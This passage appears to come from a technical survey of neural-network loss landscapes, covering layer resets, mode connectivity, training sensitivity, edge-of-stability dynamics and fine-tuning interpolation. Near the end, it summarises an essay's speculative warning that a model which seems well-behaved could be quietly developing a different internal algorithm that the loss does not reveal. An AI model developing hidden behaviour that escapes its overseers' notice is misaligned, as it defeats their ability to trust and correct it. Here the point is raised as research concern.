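| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

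On average, a single reset does less damage in deeper networks and more on ImageNet. The damage varies widely between blocks, especially for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the standard deviation is 5.36 points. On ImageNet, removing the frozen random blocks raised the error of the two deeper networks but lowered that of the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues cite the increase to suggest that the blocks are useful on ImageNet, but the ResNet-50 result doesn't support this.

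These networks used neither batch normalization nor weight decay, which made them up to about ten points less accurate on ImageNet. When the researchers added both, the layers still divided into critical and robust ones. But for many layers in these ResNet-50s, resetting the weights to their values from the end of the first epoch now hurt performance more than resetting them to their initial values. On CIFAR-10, a few layers moved very far during that epoch and ended training closer to their initial weights, which may explain the result. This explanation fits the ImageNet network less well.

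### Original and fresh random values

Setting any layer of the MNIST network to fresh random values reduced accuracy to chance, even for layers that could be returned to their own initial values without harm. Both sets of values are random and contain nothing from the training data. The results probably differ because training fits each layer to the particular random values its neighbors started with.

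Suppose a unit has initial weights (0.8, −0.6) and trained weights (0.9, −0.5). For the input (2, −1), its output is 2.3 after training and 2.2 if its weights are reset to their initial values. With newly drawn weights of (−0.5, 0.7), the weighted sum is −1.7, so a ReLU outputs zero. Training has fitted the next layer to a unit that responds strongly to this input, so the error of 0.1 from resetting the weights does little harm, while the error of 2.3 from drawing new ones does a lot.

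Robust ResNet blocks also tolerated fresh random values. Each block outputs x + F(x), where x is the input carried forward by a skip connection and F is the part with weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that x dominates the sum. If F(x) is a tenth as long as x, replacing it with an unrelated vector of the same length changes the output by only about 14%. The final layer of a ResNet has no skip connection, and it tolerated its initial values but not fresh ones.

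### Module criticality

Fully resetting a module tests only the endpoint of the path back to its initial weights. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) measured how far each module can move along the straight line toward its initial weights, and how much random noise it tolerates there. Their modules are single convolutional or fully connected layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues reset whole ResNet blocks. In a ResNet-18, most modules could still return all the way to their initial weights with little damage.

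The criticality of module i is the smallest value of

αᵢ² ‖θ_T⁽ⁱ⁾ − θ₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / σᵢ²

that keeps the network working. Here αᵢ is the module's position on the line and σᵢ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to its weights, both between 0 and 1. "Working" means that the average training error under this noise stays below a chosen limit, which was 10% in the main comparisons. In words, the measure is the squared distance still separating the module from its initial weights, divided by the variance of the noise it tolerates at that point.

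For example, suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. If the first is best at α = 0.2 with σ = 0.05, its criticality is (2/0.05)² = 1,600. If the second must stay at α = 0.9 and tolerates only σ = 0.02, its criticality is (9/0.02)² = 202,500. A module that works at its initial weights with a little noise has a criticality of zero. A network's criticality is the sum of its modules' criticalities.

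Chatterji and colleagues expected networks with low criticality to generalize well, meaning that their error on new data would be close to their training error. A module that works near its random starting point depends less on the details of the training data. They derive the bound

test error ≤ ε + √[(μ′/4 + log(m/δ) + smaller terms)/(m − 1)],

where ε is the limit on training error, m the number of training examples and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. μ′ is a version of network criticality in which all modules move and receive noise together. The bound also assumes that moving back and adding noise never improves the test error.

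This bound is too loose to be useful as a guarantee. The ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 comparison had a criticality of 220,000. Substituting that value for μ′, with 50,000 training images, gives an error limit above 100%. The measure may still be useful for ranking networks, which is how the researchers tested it.

Nine architectures were ranked by network criticality and by the gap between test and training error. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best of the older measures reached 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. A τ of 0.55 means that network criticality put 28 of the 36 pairs in the right order. But 14 of the 36 pairs compare a fully connected network with a convolutional one, and on CIFAR-10 the fully connected networks had gaps more than three times as large as any of the others. Among the seven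 convolutional networks, the measure ordered 14 of 21 pairs correctly on each dataset, where guessing would average 10.5. On CIFAR-100 it correctly put ResNet-101 ahead of the other ResNets. But VGG-11 had the lowest criticality of all nine networks, which should predict the smallest gap, and its gap was the largest of any convolutional network.

### Lines for single blocks

Chatterji and colleagues moved one critical and one non-critical module of a ResNet-18 in a straight line back toward their initial weights, and the loss and error rose steadily for each. Vlaar and Frankle moved whole blocks of a ResNet-18 and found a steady rise in loss for some blocks but a barrier for others, although the loss had a plateau when they moved the entire network. Deeper ResNets generally had higher barriers for individual blocks. Mismatched batch-normalization statistics may explain part of the disagreement.

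Blocks with barriers also seem to need a high learning rate. The network reached 92.2% test accuracy when every block started training at a rate of 0.1. Lowering the rate to 0.01 only for the blocks without barriers gave 91.8%. Lowering it only for the blocks with barriers gave 90.1%, although the barriers disappeared. A VGG-11 showed the same pattern, with 92.0% and 90.4%.

### Resets in transformers

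Transformers contain two main kinds of sub-layer, each with a skip connection around it. Attention sub-layers combine information from different words, and feed-forward sub-layers process each word's signal separately. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, applied a simpler criticality measure to translation models. They moved one sub-layer toward its initial weights and recorded the smallest α at which the BLEU score fell by less than 0.5. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

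Their models had an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The decoder's self-attention, which relates the words of the translation to one another, generally mattered least, and its feed-forward sub-layers mattered most. The encoder layers nearest the input and the decoder layers nearest the output mattered more than the others. The pattern held across random seeds and model sizes. Wang and Tu could identify most of the important parts after three or four epochs of training, but not from the initial weights.

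A full reset and a criticality score can disagree. When Wang and Tu removed the output of some lower feed-forward sub-layers in the decoder, the model failed. Those sub-layers still had low criticality, because the model worked again once their weights were a short way along the line from their initial to their trained values.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports the effect of replacing the weights of one feed-forward sub-layer with fresh random values in GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, and in an image transformer. The first layer was by far the most sensitive in both models, and resetting middle layers tended to do more harm than resetting later ones. The study attributes the resilience of the other layers partly to skip connections and partly to the small size of standard random weights.

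Even the milder damage could be considerable. Replacing one feed-forward sub-layer lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 76.6% on a news classification task and from 87.5% to 68.8% on film reviews. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, it raised the loss from 4.52 to 6.97, so perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from about 92 to 1,064.

Tests that remove layers don't agree on which ones matter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. But *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M, ablating the first layer did no harm, while ablating the second raised perplexity by 2,737%. The changes in perplexity ranged from a 0.6% improvement to a 63,419% increase. Removing a layer is different from resetting it, but these results suggest that findings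 about which layers matter in one model may not apply to another.

Which layers can be moved back without harm also depends on the task. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) took a language model that had been further trained on multilingual text and reset six adjacent layers at a time to their weights from before that training. Resetting layers 27 to 32 hardly changed reading comprehension (up 0.4 percentage points) but lowered a translation score by 18.5 points. Resetting layers 5 to 10 improved both, by 4.1 and 0.75 points respectively. The earlier weights were already pretrained, so these results don't show what would happen if the layers were reset to random weights.

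### Why a layer can move far and still be resettable

How far a layer's weights move during training is a poor guide to whether the layer is critical. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between the two in their MNIST network and only a weak one in a ResNet-50 without batch normalization. *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* likewise finds that measures computed from the weights alone lose their ability to predict how layers behave.

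One reason is that a layer may have moved mostly in flat directions, like the second weight in the narrow-trench example. Batch normalization creates such directions because it cancels any rescaling of the layer before it.

Another reason is that moving a layer back may not change the predicted labels. Zhang and colleagues measured classification error, so a reset counts as harmless if it makes the network less confident but the correct label still scores highest.

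The choice of distance measure matters too. In a VGG-16, a few weights in the upper layers changed a lot, so these layers had moved far when measured by the largest change in any single weight. Their average movement was small, and the average matched their robustness much better.

### Layers acting together

In a six-layer MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues could reset any one of the upper five layers without harm, but not all five at once. The same was true of the robust blocks in deep ResNets. Resetting alternate layers worked much better, and about half the layers could be reset together if they were chosen well.

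Resetting one layer at a time misses such failures because one layer can make up for the loss of another. Suppose a network needs a score of 2 to choose the correct label, and each of two blocks contributes 3. If resetting a block removes its contribution, resetting either one leaves a score of 3, which is enough, but resetting both leaves 0. In the second-order expansion of the loss, resetting layers A and B together adds the term δ_AᵀH_ABδ_B, which is absent when either layer is reset alone. Here δ_A and δ_B are the changes to the two layers, and H_AB is the part of the Hessian that links them.

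The term can also be negative, so single resets may exaggerate the damage from a joint reset. For example, a network that multiplies two weights and should output 1 is correct both at its initial weights (1, 1) and at its trained weights (2, 0.5). Resetting only the first weight gives 0.5 and resetting only the second gives 2, but resetting both gives 1.

The first kind of failure occurs in language models. Wang and Tu could remove three or four of the least important sub-layers together without loss, but removing more did significant harm. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent tried to remove layers from a small language model while losing no more than one BLEU point. It could remove one layer if it then adjusted some of the remaining weights. Without such adjustments, removing any pair of layers chosen by the standard criteria lowered scores by 8 to 15 points on one type of task.

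A layer can be reset without harm even if it learned something useful. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) separates two tests for fine-tuned models. Reversion undoes selected changes and measures the loss in performance, while retention keeps only those changes and measures how much of the improvement remains. Changes that can be undone with little loss in performance can still recover much of the improvement on their own.

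*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes a retention test on OLMo, an open language model. The researchers inserted layers 8 to 14 from various stages of fine-tuning into the pretrained model. With the layers from step 20,000, the model solved an average of 47.3 out of 87 mathematics problems. With those from the end of fine-tuning, it solved 41.7, even though the complete model had improved on competition problems later in training. Later versions of these layers may depend more on changes elsewhere in the model.

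Freezing layers at their initial weights before training is a different test from resetting them afterward, because the rest of the network can adapt to the frozen layers. Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers while keeping the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, at their initial random values. These models performed competitively on language modeling. This shows that the query and key weights don't need training, but it doesn't show that they could be reset in an ordinary trained transformer.

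*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) shows that temporarily changing a text encoder's training task improved it only if its low layers could learn during that phase. But copying those low layers into a model trained without the extra phase made its representations worse than those of either original model, because its other layers had developed alongside different low layers.

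### Training again after a partial reset

If mismatched layers are the problem, further training might repair them. Vlaar and Frankle tested this by resetting one block of a trained ResNet-18 to random weights and training the whole network again on CIFAR-10. They did the same with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Training from entirely random weights gave 92.2% test accuracy.

| Block reset | Other blocks trained on CIFAR-10 | Other blocks pretrained on ImageNet |
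|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.79% | 89.97% |
| 2 | 91.83% | 89.91% |
| 3 | 92.35% | 91.78% |
| 4 | 90.97% | 92.78% |

Six of the eight partly reset networks performed worse than the network trained from scratch, even though most of their weights already encoded something useful. Some of the differences are small, and the standard deviations over ten runs are about 0.2 points. The learning rate may also have contributed to the ImageNet results. Vlaar and Frankle started at 0.001 instead of 0.1 in pretrained settings, and a randomly initialized block may learn too slowly at that rate.

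*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Resetting the weights around a pretrained attention sub-layer changes the scale and distribution of its inputs, so its trained weights may no longer produce the attention patterns learned in pretraining. Training then starts with a mismatch between the sub-layer and its inputs that a fully random network doesn't have.

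But other networks recover well. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* reports that fine-tuning restored accuracy on all three text classification tasks after one feed-forward sub-layer was reset. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that resetting any single layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, before fine-tuning usually made little difference. The exception was the first layer, which mattered on a test of grammatical judgment.

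Resetting some layers to their initial weights can even improve a model. Wang and Tu reset a group of unimportant sub-layers and trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps. The BLEU score for English to French rose from 40.75 to 41.03, while the same amount of extra training without a reset lowered it to 40.63. For English to German, the gain was only 0.14 points. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that resetting the last one to three layers of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 before fine-tuning improved speech recognition, especially with only ten minutes of training data. Those layers held less of the information about sounds and words that the new task needed. The same may be true of the last block of the ImageNet network, whose reset gave the best result in Vlaar and Frankle's experiment.

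## How does the course of training decide which solution is reached?

In image classifiers, the first part of training, often just a few percent of the run, usually determines which region of the loss landscape the network ends up in. At the very start, changing a single weight can send it to a different region. The early training data, the learning rate and the batch size also have lasting effects. But networks that end up far apart in weight space often make similar predictions, so a different region doesn't always mean a different solution in practice.

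### Branching a training run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for t steps and made two copies. They trained both copies to the end on the same dataset, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two trained networks. They define the barrier as the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends, and treat anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier. Two networks without a barrier between them have linear mode connectivity.

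When the copies separated at step 0, they had only their initial weights in common. A small MNIST network still had a barrier of less than one point. In all the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as the researchers made the copies later, and it disappeared at these points:

| Network | No barrier if copied at or after | Share of the run |
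|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared at a later branching point, and the barrier for Inception-v3 remained even at the latest one tested.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the pattern by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 copy for the full number of steps, no matter when they had made it, and restarted the learning rate schedule each time. The barriers were the same as before, so the pattern depends on the state of the network at step t rather than on the remaining training time.

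The same property predicts whether a network can reach full accuracy after pruning, in which researchers delete the smallest weights and retrain the rest. A ResNet-20 that kept 16.8% of its weights, reset to their initial values, was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. Pruned networks reached full accuracy only if copies of them trained on different data orders had no barrier between them. To meet this condition, the larger networks needed their remaining weights reset to an early checkpoint instead of to their initial values.

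### Changing a single weight

Different data orders push the copies apart at every step, so this experiment can't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all of that noise. Both copies saw the same images in the same order and ended up identical if nothing else was changed. The researchers then altered the weights of one copy once, at step t, and let both finish training.

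When a ResNet-20 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, changing the initial weights by only 0.01% of their size led to a large loss barrier between the changed and unchanged networks at the end of training. A change of this scale to a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Such a change is well below the random variation that computer hardware normally introduces, so two ordinary runs with the same initial weights and data can end in different regions of the loss landscape.

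The sensitivity fades quickly. By step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier.

The second-order expansion shows how a tiny difference can grow. If two copies differ by a small δ, one step of gradient descent changes the difference to approximately

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)δₜ,

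where I leaves a vector unchanged. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. The difference shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η, but grows if λ is negative or greater than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, it grows by 10% per step, which is a factor of almost 14,000 after 100 steps. In the real networks, however, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The formula explains why small differences can grow, but it doesn't predict how fast they do.

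A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, made training less sensitive, as did a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two did not remove the barriers caused by changes to the initial weights. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the study's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

Pretrained networks are usually far less sensitive. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after full pretraining on CIFAR-100, a change of 1% at the start left no measurable barrier. In some language models, though, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive.

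### Poor data early in training

The branching experiments change the order of the data but not its content. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, changed the content for a limited time. They shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which blurred out the fine detail. They trained a convolutional network on these images first, and then on sharp images for another 160 epochs, as many as a normal network received.

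If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal. In another test, the researchers blurred the images for only 40 epochs but varied when the blur began. The damage was greatest when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and blur much later had little or no effect. They call the sensitive phase a critical period, after the similar phase in young animals, when poor vision in one eye can cause permanent damage.

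Networks that first trained on upside-down images or with swapped labels recovered quickly, with no lasting harm. Replacing the images with pure noise harmed the network, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about real images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that real ones have no fine structure.

To find out what changes inside the network, they used the Fisher information, a matrix F that measures how strongly the outputs depend on the weights. A small weight change δ alters the output probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to δᵀFδ. The total Fisher information rose sharply early in training and fell once accuracy leveled off. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell in the same pattern.

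The middle layers normally had the most Fisher information, but in a network trained on blurred images, the top layer had the most. If the images became sharp early enough, the information moved back to the middle layers. If they became sharp after the critical period, its distribution hardly changed. This fits the idea that the network's reliance on certain layers becomes fixed, though a matching curve doesn't prove that this causes the damage.

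Critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate, although they lasted longer, so they can't be explained only by the learning rate having fallen too far for the network to recover by the time the blur ended. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces them in simpler networks without nonlinear activation functions, where two input pathways compete much as two eyes do. The damage was greater in deeper networks and also depended on the structure of the data.

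### The limit that the learning rate puts on curvature

The learning rate affects which solution is reached because it determines which regions of the landscape are too sharply curved for training to stay in. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from a minimum by 1 − ηλ, the same factor that governs the gap between two copies. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature λ of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weight lands farther away each time. Training can settle into the minimum only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

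Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue, called the sharpness, during gradient descent on the full training set. The sharpness kept rising until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, a process they call progressive sharpening. In one small network with a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss jumped after about 215 more steps. After that, the loss continued to fall, with many ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, a regime they call the edge of stability.

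The limit can exclude a large part of the landscape. When the researchers trained a VGG on CIFAR-10 with very small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A run with a learning rate of 0.01 could not have settled in a region nearly that sharp.

The second-order expansion predicts that such a run should fail, so higher-order terms must keep training stable. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) analyzes how this happens. A simple example is a loss containing the term ½yx², where the weight y is also the curvature along x. The term's slope along y is ½x², which is positive whenever x is nonzero, so gradient descent lowers y. Wider swings in x lower the curvature faster, until the swings die down.

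The cause of the rise in sharpness is less clear. *Self-Stabilization* assumes this rise without explaining it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it stabilizes and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

### Small batches and the break-even point

SGD has a stricter limit because the curvature differs from one batch to the next. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, use a model in which SGD is stable along the steepest direction if

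(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − S)/(S(N − 1)) ≤ 1.

Here λ is the curvature in that direction, s is its standard deviation across training examples, N is the number of examples and S is the batch size. The break-even point is the moment when the left side first reaches 1. If S = N, the second term is zero and the limit is again λ = 2/η.

For a large dataset with η = 0.1, λ = 15 and s = 50, the first term is 0.25 and the second is about 25/S. With batches of 100, the total is 0.5 and training is stable, but with batches of 10 the total rises to 2.75, so training has to move to a flatter region.

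The measurements agree with the model's main prediction. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature along the path was 26.27 at a learning rate of 0.1, where the full-batch limit is 20, and 211.17 at a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is 200. Larger batches also led to higher curvature. Curvature peaked early, when the network classified about 60% of its training images correctly.

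Language models often train near such a limit too. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its second-order expansion and simulated further training at different learning rates. Because negative curvature would make the simulation diverge at every learning rate, they added enough curvature to cancel it before simulating.

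At many checkpoints, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one. In one example, it was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times. With small batches, the models stayed away from the edge of stability for most of training. A very high peak learning rate of 0.04 took training past the edge, to about ten times the estimated limit, and the final loss was worse.

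### Starting above the limit

If the learning rate exceeds 2/η's counterpart at initialization, the run can move abruptly to a flatter region. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this the catapult effect. They derive it for a network with n hidden units that should output zero for a single training example. Its output f and curvature λ change at each step according to

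fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4).

With λ₀ as the initial curvature, the model has three phases. Below a learning rate of 2/λ₀, a wide network keeps nearly the same curvature and converges close to where it started. Above 4/λ₀, training diverges. In between, the output grows at first, but its growth reduces the curvature until training becomes stable. These are the values for n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and a learning rate of 1.5, for which the stability limit is 1.33:

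| Step | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (f²/2) | 0.5 | 30 | 185 | 37 | 0.6 |
| Curvature | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The loss rises to 370 times its initial value, then falls toward zero, and the curvature ends at about 0.12. A run with a learning rate below 1 would have finished with a curvature close to 2. Both runs fit the example perfectly, and the learning rate alone determines which solution the network reaches.

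Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same phases in wide convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error. For networks with ReLUs, the upper limit was about 12/λ₀. A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was most accurate in the catapult range. But flatness itself may not cause better accuracy. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that flatter solutions do better on new data in some settings and worse in others.

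### The late fall in learning rate

Most large training runs lower the learning rate toward the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains why this helps by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river, but noise makes them bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the rate lets them settle near the river, and the loss drops to reflect the progress they have already made.

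If the loss across the valley is quadratic with curvature a, and the gradient noise has variance 1, the bouncing adds an average of η/(2(2 − ηa)) to the loss. With a = 10, this is 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 0.0026 at 0.01. The lower rate also makes progress along the river ten times slower, which is why the rate is lowered late in training.

A lower learning rate also raises the limit on curvature. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate so that the limit rose from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new limit. Kalra and colleagues saw the same rise in transformers trained on web text. They also found progressive sharpening in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, by measuring how large a step along the update direction has to be before the loss increases. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026)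 measures how much a random weight change alters a model's predictions, using checkpoints from five language models. This sensitivity rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. However, the curvature doesn't always reach the new limit. After large cuts, Cai and colleagues saw some models stay below it for the rest of the run.

Late drops in the learning rate seem to have less influence on which region the network ends up in. In the branching experiment, ResNet-20's learning rate dropped tenfold at steps 32,000 and 48,000. Copies made at step 2,000 went through both drops separately and still had no barrier between them at the end.

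### Different weights and the same function

A barrier between two networks shows only that mixtures of their weights perform badly. The networks may still compute the same function, and even if they compute different functions, they may be equally accurate on new data. Checking either possibility requires separate tests.

Part of the problem is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden ReLU units that computes

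v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x).

A two-unit ReLU network with input weights w = (2, −2), output weights v = (1, −1) and no biases outputs 2x. Swapping the two units gives w = (−2, 2) and v = (−1, 1), which still outputs 2x. But halfway between these two networks every weight is zero, so the output is always zero, and this barrier comes entirely from the order of the units.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three algorithms that reorder the units of one network to match those of another. After this reordering, they found no loss barrier between ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10. They argue that, once the units match, neural network loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin.

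They give a counterexample to that claim themselves, and their results also depend on the width of the networks and the length of training. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) describes a further difficulty with merging several networks. The standard method matches each network to the average of the others, but that average may perform badly and lie outside any basin. The study proposes merging the networks in pairs instead.

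Kwok and colleagues tried matching on their ResNet-20 copies, and it did not reduce the barriers at all. This is surprising, since the copies had started from nearly identical weights. The failure of matching suggests that the copies computed different functions, though a better matching method might have found an order that removes the barrier. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar signals in their last block, which supports a real difference between the copies.

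However, accuracy on new data hardly changed. In all ResNet settings, the networks classified 88% to 90% of test images correctly. Combining the predictions of two copies generally helped more when their internal signals were less similar, which suggests that these copies made different mistakes. That pattern did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

Distance in weight space is not enough to show that two runs have found separate solutions. The ResNet-50s that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned from CIFAR-100 ended up about 39 apart, even after a change of only 0.001% at the start, yet the barrier between them was 0.00.

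Interpolating between two trained networks can produce one that performs better than either. Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick (2024), in *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains*, trained copies of a network on different data orders and found that interpolating between them could improve performance significantly. But with further training, the interpolated network failed to improve or got worse, which undid the gain. Both the gain and the later decline came almost entirely from the harder training examples. A point between two solutions can therefore perform well without being a good place to resume training.

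### Curved paths between solutions

In 2018, two research groups found curved paths of nearly constant loss between image classifiers trained from different initial weights. One of their methods starts with the straight line between two classifiers and gradually bends it to lower the loss at points along it.

In *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) move one trained network slightly toward another, rescale its weights to restore their original spread, train it briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeat. They tried this 200 times with a small MNIST network, 40 times with a ResNet-18 and 10 times with a compact transformer, the last two on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed below 0.1 along every path.

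This is good evidence that low-loss solutions connect to each other within these setups, but the title is broader than the experiments support. The networks in each comparison used identical training settings, and the method failed for ResNet-18s trained to sharp minima with Adam. Because the method retrains the network along the path, the function can change a great deal between the two ends, so networks on the same low-loss path can behave differently on new data. On the ResNet-18 paths, for example, test loss rose even though training loss stayed low.

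### Similar routes through predictions

Comparing networks by their predictions avoids the problem of unit order. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2024), Mao and colleagues treated a network's predicted probabilities on all of its examples as a single point and followed that point during training. Image classifiers with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and initial weights all moved along nearly the same low-dimensional surface. Architecture visibly affected the route, but the other choices made little difference. Larger networks moved along a similar route to smaller ones, but faster.

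The butterfly effect can make the weights of different training runs diverge while their predicted probabilities on most examples follow a common pattern as the networks improve. A low-dimensional summary of these probabilities can hide disagreement on a few examples, which may be the ones that matter in a particular use.

Language models show similar agreement between runs. The PolyPythias project, published in 2025, collected 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. The runs at each size differed in their initial weights and data order. Training generally went through the same phases, and the internal representations and scores on downstream tasks developed consistently. One run is usually a good guide to the others, but a few were clear outliers. The project didn't cover models of the size that companies now deploy.

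### Basins and algorithms

The online essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against the idea that each basin holds one algorithm. Researchers sometimes hold this idea, which implies that the basin a network enters early in training determines how it will solve its task. The essay uses the example of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones.

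One example is a small network that learns modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. When researchers examined the network's internal parts, they found that the ones that compute the general rule had begun to form almost at the start of training. These parts grew throughout training, even while memorization still determined nearly all of the output. The loss on new examples fell only once the general rule was accurate enough to replace memorization, which is why the network appears to memorize the answers, stay in that solution for a long time and only then find the rule.

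If this is right, a network's place in the visible landscape mainly reflects the algorithm that currently affects the loss most, and a second algorithm can develop at the same time without showing up in the loss. The essay gives a speculative warning for AI safety that a different algorithm could be slowly developing in a model that seems to run on a well-behaved one.

One commenter objects that this depends on how a basin is defined. On a stricter definition, all points in a basin implement exactly the same algorithm, so a network that gains a new internal part has moved to another basin, even if the loss stays flat. This definition preserves the link between basins and algorithms, but measuring the loss is then not enough to identify a basin. Other commenters point to studies in which networks with no loss barrier on the straight line between them tended to generalize in similar ways. However,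 curved low-loss paths can connect networks that rely on different mechanisms.

The essay also leaves open how far the example extends, since the modular addition network had far more weights than its task required. The example shows that important changes can occur inside a network while its loss stays flat, but not that this is common in large language models.

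## What lies on the line between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version?

The loss usually changes smoothly between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, without a plateau or a barrier. A model with weights between the two can perform better than either one. As the weights move back toward their pretrained values, accuracy tends to change gradually, but a behavior such as writing out a chain of reasoning can disappear within a short stretch of the line.

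Subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the fine-tuning update. Each point on the line is the pretrained weights plus α times this update, so α = 0 gives the pretrained model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Researchers can also set α above 1 to exaggerate the update, or below 0 to move the weights in the opposite direction.

### Starting from ImageNet weights

Vlaar and Frankle found that loss fell steadily along the line for their ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, and also for a pretrained ResNet-50 that they trained on CIFAR-100. Pretraining also improved the final accuracy. The pretrained networks needed a new final layer because the new tasks have different labels, so they could not yet do those tasks at the start of the line.

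But the pretrained networks also trained at a much lower learning rate, which could itself have kept them close to their starting point and smoothed the curve. The low rate is probably not the whole explanation, because barriers often appeared on the line when Vlaar and Frankle reset one block of the pretrained ResNet-18 before training. Starting with blocks that already work together seems to matter too.

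### The text behind the loss

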